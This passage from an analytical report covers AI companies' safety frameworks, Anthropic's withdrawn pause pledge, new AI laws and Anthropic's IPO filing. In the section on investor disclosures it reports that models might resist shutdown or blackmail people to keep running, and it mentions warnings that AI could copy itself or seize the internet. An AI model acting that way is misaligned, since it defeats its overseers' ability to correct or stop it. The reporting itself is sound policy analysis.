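| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
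| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | no framework | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | no framework | F | F (0.33) |

Of the four companies without a framework, Mistral and Z.ai had promised one in Seoul, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

Both gradings rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as the strongest, but neither rates any company's framework as good. They differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they judged only the explicit commitments in the frameworks, where Meta is more definite and Google relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google does much better when graders also consider its research and its reports on individual models.

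The institute's reviewers were most worried about whether the commitments would last. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, which were similar to what the companies had promised in Seoul for the extreme case. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

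### What the grades leave out

Google DeepMind gave the most substantial reply. When SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published ratings in July 2025, it told the Guardian that its safety work extended well beyond what the ratings captured. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index answered the institute's survey, but for the first time xAI did not.

Google has a point. A framework is a statement of intentions, and a company can be more or less careful than its documents suggest. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers normally publish them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method overrates companies that promise much and follow through poorly. It also can't detect a threshold that a company has set too high, or an auditor it has picked for being lenient.

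Including conduct only partly helps the index avoid this problem. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out the protection of model weights, where the White House signatories had looked weakest, because companies disclose so little about it. The institute is also not a neutral judge. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement from the institute's own campaign to ban superintelligence. A developer could reasonably reject that statement and still test its models well.

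Some of the index's evidence about conduct is still useful. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing relates to its own use of new models, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Grading the frameworks alone would not have revealed this. But the answer also exposed OpenAI, the company that disclosed the most, to criticism, so the others may conclude that it is safer to say less.

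The grades are probably most useful for comparing frameworks and for identifying provisions that a company could feasibly adopt, since a rival already has. They are poor evidence of how safe a particular model is.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it is to establish that a company has broken the Seoul commitments. Google released the model to the public on 25 March without a model card. It said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow at general availability. Google published a short card on 16 April and added more detail later that month.

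Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* recounts that Google wrote in the card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for help with serious cyberattacks. An alert threshold is lower than the level at which Google's framework requires stronger safeguards, and Google did not claim that the model had reached that level. The delay still mattered because the public had been using the model for at least three weeks before it could learn how close the model was to that level.

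At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The campaign group PauseAI had organised the letter. The signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and setting a dangerous precedent, and asked it to clarify its position. They cited the companies' promises to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing the risks of their models.

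Google responded that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It told Time magazine that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks, some of them by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers.

Google has a fair case on the wording. The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it but sets no date for publishing the results, and a report published three weeks after release is still a public report. The parliamentarians have the stronger case on the purpose of the promise, because people need a safety report when they decide whether to use a model, and governments need it while they can still object. The text also makes no exception for experimental releases, and the promise would mean little if a company could postpone its report by calling a release experimental.

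Britain and South Korea had brokered the commitments, but neither government had been given the power to rule on a breach, so nobody could settle whether Google had broken them. The letter may have embarrassed Google, which was the only penalty available.

### When the promises became law

By then, lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning parts of the Seoul commitments into law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that could cause systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

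*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and it is stricter than the Seoul text about what the framework must contain. Signatories must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under the Seoul text, a model could pass all of a company's thresholds, leaving the company with none to monitor. Signatories to the code must also report to the AI Office on a model's safety before they put it on the European market. They recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art".

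Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to other parts, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Act allows fines for noncompliance, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU scheduled the power to impose these fines to begin in August 2026.

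Signing the code does not guarantee good safety practices, or at least not ones that outsiders can see. A few months after the code was published, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' safety practices fell below the code's standard. Mistral signed but still has no public framework. It may have given one to the AI Office, since the code requires companies to submit the full framework to regulators but does not require them to publish it.

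California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its strictest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The main difference from the Seoul commitments is the legal duty to comply. Companies still write their own rules, but breaking them can now cost up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires a public report on each new frontier model before or at the time of its release. If it had applied in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time it released the model, regardless of what it called the release.

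A million-dollar fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" is hard to violate. The fine may even encourage such language, because precise promises now carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company can also still rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

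The laws seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But some companies now keep a compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic published one in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to match the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If California's law covers only the compliance document, OpenAI could drop those further practices without paying a fine.

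## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind them. It was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the general promise, and it now commits to pause only in situations that depend on its competitors. Every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy is still online, so anyone can trace how the promise changed.

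### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, borrowing the idea from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 and similar models were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, or if it substantially raised the risk that somebody could use it to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it could meet the requirements for that model's level.

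Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute measures how much training has gone into a model, including the effect of better methods. Anthropic aimed to set a warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level. If a model crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

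In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies were no better. If their models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments. A commercial rival with weaker safeguards would hardly have qualified. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

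Still, Anthropic could change the promise whenever it wanted, without any outsider's agreement. Its board only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, and publish the new text before acting on it.

### The revisions before 2026

Anthropic kept the pledge in its first revisions of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the phrase. But the company loosened the rules for deciding when the pledge applied. From October 2024, it tested models every six months instead of every three and no longer required the sixfold buffer. A model's ability to copy itself and operate alone now only prompted further tests, instead of automatically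 moving the model up a level.

Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of the changes that it had broken the letter of the policy in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. It judged the danger minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. That conclusion may have been right, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one and nobody knew how to measure the buffer reliably, but it meant that Anthropic relaxed requirements it had itself missed.

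Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May it decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, arguing that the few employees able to do so added little to the overall risk.

By early 2026 the thresholds were getting hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, though it gave a different reason.

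### What version 3.0 promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two commitments to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

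| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| When Anthropic must hold back | Its safeguards fall behind its models | It has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors are already safer |
| A careless rival is close behind | Anthropic still pauses, except in an extreme emergency | No commitment to pause |
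| The evidence is unclear | Anthropic pauses training and investigates | Anthropic uses its best judgment |

Neither commitment applies when a single careless competitor is about level with Anthropic. This is probably the most likely situation, because it takes only one such company. A significant lead is also rare. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

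The burden of proof has also changed. In 2023, uncertainty about whether a model was dangerous was a reason to stop. Anthropic now has to stop only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often lack this information.

Later versions only partly address these gaps. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may pause in other circumstances as well, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which does not commit it to pausing. The July version also clarifies that a model does not count as highly capable if AI progress stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and it argues that a steady trend may well stay steady. But the commitments to delay depend on this threshold,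 so under the clarified definition they may take effect later or not at all.

### Why Anthropic gave up the general pledge

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which each company acts sensibly but together they produce a result none of them wants. It argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but it gave up the pledge because it expected that it would.

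Some safeguards also achieve little unless every developer adopts them. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends security that would stop even attackers backed by the most powerful states. A single company could in principle build this, at great expense, but attackers who couldn't steal Claude could still steal an equally capable model from a competitor with weaker security. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies, and eventually governments, to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

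Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and writes that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thinks people got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. But Anthropic gave them reason to think so. In its 2023 footnote, it refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse, and in version 3.0 it describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

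GovAI concludes, on balance, that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. This seems right. A pledge that Anthropic no longer intended to honour would have reassured people without reducing any risk, and governments might have planned around it. But if Anthropic would never have paused while a rival was close, the pledge had also overstated the company's caution in earlier years, while lawmakers were building on similar frameworks.

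### What the critics object to

Critics mainly argue that competition is the reason to make such a promise. A company with no close rival can pause without losing much, so it hardly needs to bind itself. The promise matters when a company would lose customers and prestige by pausing, and version 3.0 drops the obligation in just those conditions.

The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* goes further by treating Anthropic's reputation for responsibility as a market position. It notes that the company gave up its last binding commitment, raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building. This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show why Anthropic changed the policy. The company could sincerely believe its argument about careless rivals and also benefit from it.

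The criticism also applies if Anthropic's executives are entirely sincere. They still have to judge, under commercial pressure, whether they have a significant lead and whether a rival is careless, and both judgments can release them from a costly obligation. A firm rule would have protected them against wishful thinking in these judgments.

### Two companies, one dangerous model each

A simple example with invented numbers helps to test both arguments. Company A is careful and company B is careless, and they are equally advanced. Each can train a dangerous new model now or pause until it has better safeguards. If A goes ahead, its model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while B's has a 6 percent chance. A company that pauses adds no risk. For small probabilities it is accurate enough to add the two:

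total risk = risk from A + risk from B

| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 8% | 2% |
| A pauses | 6% + x | 0% |

Here x is the harm done by A's absence. B might win A's customers and researchers, face less pressure to match A's precautions, or miss out on safety research that A would have published. Pausing alone makes the world safer if x is less than 2 points and less safe if x is more than 2 points.

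Anthropic's case for continuing therefore requires that its pause would make the rival more dangerous, by more than the risk Anthropic would remove by stopping. It isn't enough for the rival to be careless already. Such an increase is possible, but nobody has measured it. A pause of a few weeks gives B little time to pull ahead, so x is probably small. After a year, A might no longer matter, and x could be large. The argument is also weaker the more dangerous A's own model is. If that model had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, B would have to become much more dangerous before A should continue.

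Now suppose that both companies adopt Anthropic's clause about a significant lead. Neither is ahead, so neither pauses, and the total risk is 8 percent. If both had made and kept the 2023 pledge, the risk would have been zero. This is the critics' best argument, because it shows that the new clause can fail even when every company follows it honestly.

But an unconditional pledge by A alone also has a weakness. B knows that A will stop whatever happens, so B can win the market by continuing and gains nothing by stopping. A might do better to promise to pause if B does, which gives B a reason to agree, provided each can check that the other has stopped. Anthropic's second commitment is somewhat similar, but it takes effect only after competitors have strong safeguards, so they have to act first.

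### How OpenAI and Google allow for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company lower its safeguard requirements in response to competitors, but keeps them in place by default. To lower them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

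Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many developers would have to do so or what evidence would count, which gives Google a lot of discretion.

Of these clauses, OpenAI's sets the strictest conditions for relaxing safeguards. In the two-company example, A couldn't use the clause merely because B was close behind. B would first have to build the dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and A would have to confirm this. But OpenAI still judges the evidence itself, and a company that waits for such proof may already have lost its lead.

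OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company also tightened its monitoring during development, with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. These steps made OpenAI's practice stricter, but if the rewrite removes the need to confirm what a rival has done, OpenAI's clause on competitors will come much closer to Anthropic's.

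### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

In place of the general pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. It says the Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress on them publicly.

Some of the goals are easier to meet than others. By April 2026 Anthropic had met its goal of launching several ambitious research projects, which it could do without getting any results, much as Responsible Care's members could follow its codes without cutting pollution. Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects. A more demanding goal was for its internal testers to find at least as many ways around its protections against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety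 Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. That is a real improvement if the comparison was fair, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

On 19 October Anthropic added a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to finish by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

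A Risk Report must describe how a model could cause a catastrophe, what tests have found, which safeguards Anthropic uses and how much risk remains. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and admit any Roadmap goals it has missed. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. Anthropic can still use the excuse it rejected in 2023, that others would create the danger anyway, but it must do so openly, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on that argument.

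Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. All staff with regular clearance were originally to see the full report, but since July Anthropic has had to show it to only 200 employees, while the rest get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change.

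Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy first approve a Risk Report and make any decisions about training or release. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism arrives after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to complete the reviews before the board considers the report, and may require this later. Until then, a review is more likely to influence the next decision than the one it examines. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to identify decisions it would have made differently without a Risk Report, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the reports restrain the company or only explain decisions it has already made.

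*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a critical commentary, praises Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports for often revealing things that are embarrassing to the companies, alarming, or enlightening. It also doubts that any rule could stop a company that wanted to game such a report. These reports give better information to regulators and the public, who would still need to be able to act on it, whereas the 2023 pledge did not rely on them to act.

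### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic has since slowed down without such a pledge. In summer 2026, it paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that Amodei denied any incident had prompted the delay.

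This is some evidence against the critics, since Anthropic accepted a costly delay that no competitor had agreed to match. It also weakens Anthropic's case against pausing alone. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leaders are often only months apart, and still thought it worthwhile. In the two-company example, a pause this short should help, because a rival would gain little from it.

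In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In 2023, the company had specified which test results would make it stop.

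## What AI companies tell investors about revenue and risk

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model. Anthropic and its founders had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (Head Topics, *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50, which raised the value to around $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

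Before selling the shares, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's finances, owners and risks to investors. Outsiders can now compare what Anthropic promised the public with what it told prospective investors. They can't yet do the same for OpenAI, which will probably not list before 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

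### Where the revenue figures come from

AI companies usually describe their growth with a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company with $4 billion in revenue in one month has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it took in far less over the previous twelve months. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its actual revenue for that year was $4.6 billion, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

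| Figure | Amount | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue for 2025 | $4.6 billion | Anthropic, in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, revenue for April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Anthropic, in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, revenue for July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus |
| Anthropic, run rate in late May 2026 | $47 billion | Futurum, a consultancy |
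| Anthropic, run rate at the end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | One unnamed source, through Reuters |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue in 2024 | $6 billion | Sherwood News |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue in 2025 | over $20 billion | OpenAI's finance chief, through Sherwood News |
| OpenAI, run rate in September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, through Axios |

Run rates don't come from audited accounts. American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but accept unaudited figures for later quarters, so an auditor has probably checked only the first figure in the table. Anthropic left its run rate blank when it first filed the prospectus on 26 October, as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports.

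The filed revenue makes the Reuters figure plausible. If Anthropic's run rate had risen in a straight line from $47 billion at the end of May to $65 billion at the end of July, and continued at that pace, it would have averaged about $69.5 billion from July through September. That implies quarterly revenue of about $17.4 billion, close to the $16.96 billion Anthropic reported.

Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable. When a customer buys an AI model through a cloud company, the developer can count the whole payment as revenue or only what remains after the cloud company takes its share. Futurum warns that Anthropic counts the whole payment, which inflates its headline revenue relative to companies that don't.

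Valuations measure what investors expect. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion and that Anthropic's round two months later valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic's rising valuation also increased its reported net loss, which was about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $94 billion came from notes and similar instruments that became more valuable as Anthropic did, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The operating loss, which excludes these adjustments, was $1.26 billion.

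### Fixed bills and uncertain income

By its amended filing in November, Anthropic had signed contracts committing it to pay about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion within twelve months of September 2026. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would earn $67.8 billion in a year, slightly less than it owes for those twelve months, so it has to keep growing or spend its savings.

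Most of these bills won't shrink if Anthropic grows more slowly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. But customers mostly pay for what they use. Slower growth could therefore leave the company short of cash and raise the risk that it defaults under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

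Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, between April and June, then lost $567 million between July and September. The loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing capacity that it rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts.

OpenAI also depends on its suppliers, though the evidence is more limited. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, examines what appears to be OpenAI's income statement. Close to half of the $34 billion in costs listed there went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI has not filed a prospectus that sets out what it owes and when, so outsiders can't examine its obligations to 2030 in the same detail as Anthropic's.

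### What a month's delay costs

The run rates allow a rough estimate of what a developer gives up by waiting. Anthropic's rose by $18 billion in the two months to the end of July, or $9 billion a month. Suppose a delay pushes the whole path back, so that the company reaches each level of revenue later than it would have:

revenue lost per month = monthly rise in run rate × months of delay ÷ 12

A one-month delay then costs the company $0.75 billion ($9 billion ÷ 12) every month until it catches up or its growth levels off. That adds up to $9 billion over a year.

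The filed figures give a somewhat lower estimate. Anthropic's revenue averaged $3.85 billion a month in the second quarter and $5.65 billion in the third, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Monthly revenue rose by about $0.6 billion each month, so a one-month lag would cost about that much each month, or roughly a tenth of third-quarter revenue.

Both estimates assume that growth is linear and depends entirely on new models. The second assumption probably makes the cost look too high, because customers also spend more as they find new uses for models they already have, and a delayed release would not stop that. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest that it sometimes lacked computing capacity. If so, a new model might have brought in less extra revenue than usual.

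The cost of a delay also depends on whether growth speeds up or slows down. A rise from $47 billion to $65 billion in two months is about 18 percent a month, and if that rate continued, the cost of a delay would grow along with revenue. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters and then rose by only 47 percent in the third. If growth keeps slowing, a delay will cost less than it would at 18 percent a month.

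A delay could cost much more than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that customers wait, and some may switch to a rival and stay there. Five customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney. Losing one of average size would cost about 5 percent of revenue, half as much as a one-month lag.

Even so, Anthropic could afford to wait for a while. By these estimates, a six-week delay like the one Amodei announced would cost $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion a month if it set back all of the company's growth. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then received another $79.4 billion from the share sale.

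The share price probably puts more pressure on Anthropic than lost sales do. If investors took a delay as a sign that the company was falling behind, its valuation could fall in an afternoon by far more than the revenue it would lose. A 1% drop in a $2 trillion valuation is $20 billion, more than twice what a one-month lag would cost in a year.

### Two audiences for the same dangers

Anthropic's first public filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, devoted 38 pages to risks when it sold shares in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it run with a high degree of autonomy.

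Anthropic gave investors much the same account of misuse as it gave the public. It warned investors that its models could help people develop weapons, commit fraud and carry out cyberattacks, and it described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 targets in September 2025. It had announced that attack in November 2025, as Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului* reported at the time.

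Anthropic has described loss of control more vividly to the public than to investors. It told investors that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It had already publicly described blackmail attempts by its models. In September 2026, Amodei went further, warning that an AI in command of many agents might be able to seize the whole internet in as little as six months to a year.

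The warning about jobs was also less specific for investors than for the public. Investors read that AI might disrupt the economy as earlier technologies had, "but greater in magnitude". In 2025 Amodei had said publicly that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

What Anthropic told the public and what it told investors differ most on whether it would slow down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would train and release its models only as fast as it could be confident of their safety, and would not bend to business or political pressure. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic told investors it would not pace AI development alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators.

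According to thezvi, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, but also warned them that AI's contribution to its research could cause progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

The promise and the prospectus don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic also warned that its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense, and its delay in November fits the promise better than thezvi's reading. But Anthropic's statements could be quoted to support both an investor's expectation that it would keep up with its rivals and a citizen's expectation that it would wait for safety.

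In 2025 Amodei compared AI companies that hide the dangers of their products to tobacco companies, which knew of dangers, kept quiet and "certainly didn't prevent them". Anthropic has disclosed dangers, but by that standard it must also prevent them.

A prospectus also describes harm in terms of its effect on investors. Anthropic warns that its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulation, and damage to its reputation and business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic also told investors that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's own models caused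 no harm. Barnett and King make the same argument about shared reputation, which Anthropic presents here as a risk to its share price.

### Why a prospectus lists every danger

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one the company had to disclose. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company faces no comparable penalty for warning of a danger that never arrives, so its lawyers have good reason to include every serious risk they can think of.

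For this reason, a stark warning is weak evidence of what executives believe. If one company's managers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand and another's put it at one in ten, lawyers would probably advise both companies to include the same sentence about existential risk. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

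The warning may become even less informative as other companies copy it. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, treats it as a model for later offerings. Once one developer has warned that AI could destroy humanity, a rival's lawyers would find it hard to justify omitting the warning.

Admissions about specific incidents are better evidence than general warnings. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, which gives companies a reason to mention real incidents. Readers can learn more about Anthropic's safeguards from the Chinese hacking campaign than from a general statement that criminals may get past them.

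Anthropic's executives also issued similar warnings before the company had any shares to sell to the public, so securities law doesn't explain those earlier warnings. They could still have served other purposes, such as recruiting staff or impressing lawmakers.

A company selling shares also has a reason to present itself as an ordinary business. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's filing downplayed both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. David Hsu of the Wharton School still found the filing alarming. He told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

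### Who can overrule the shareholders

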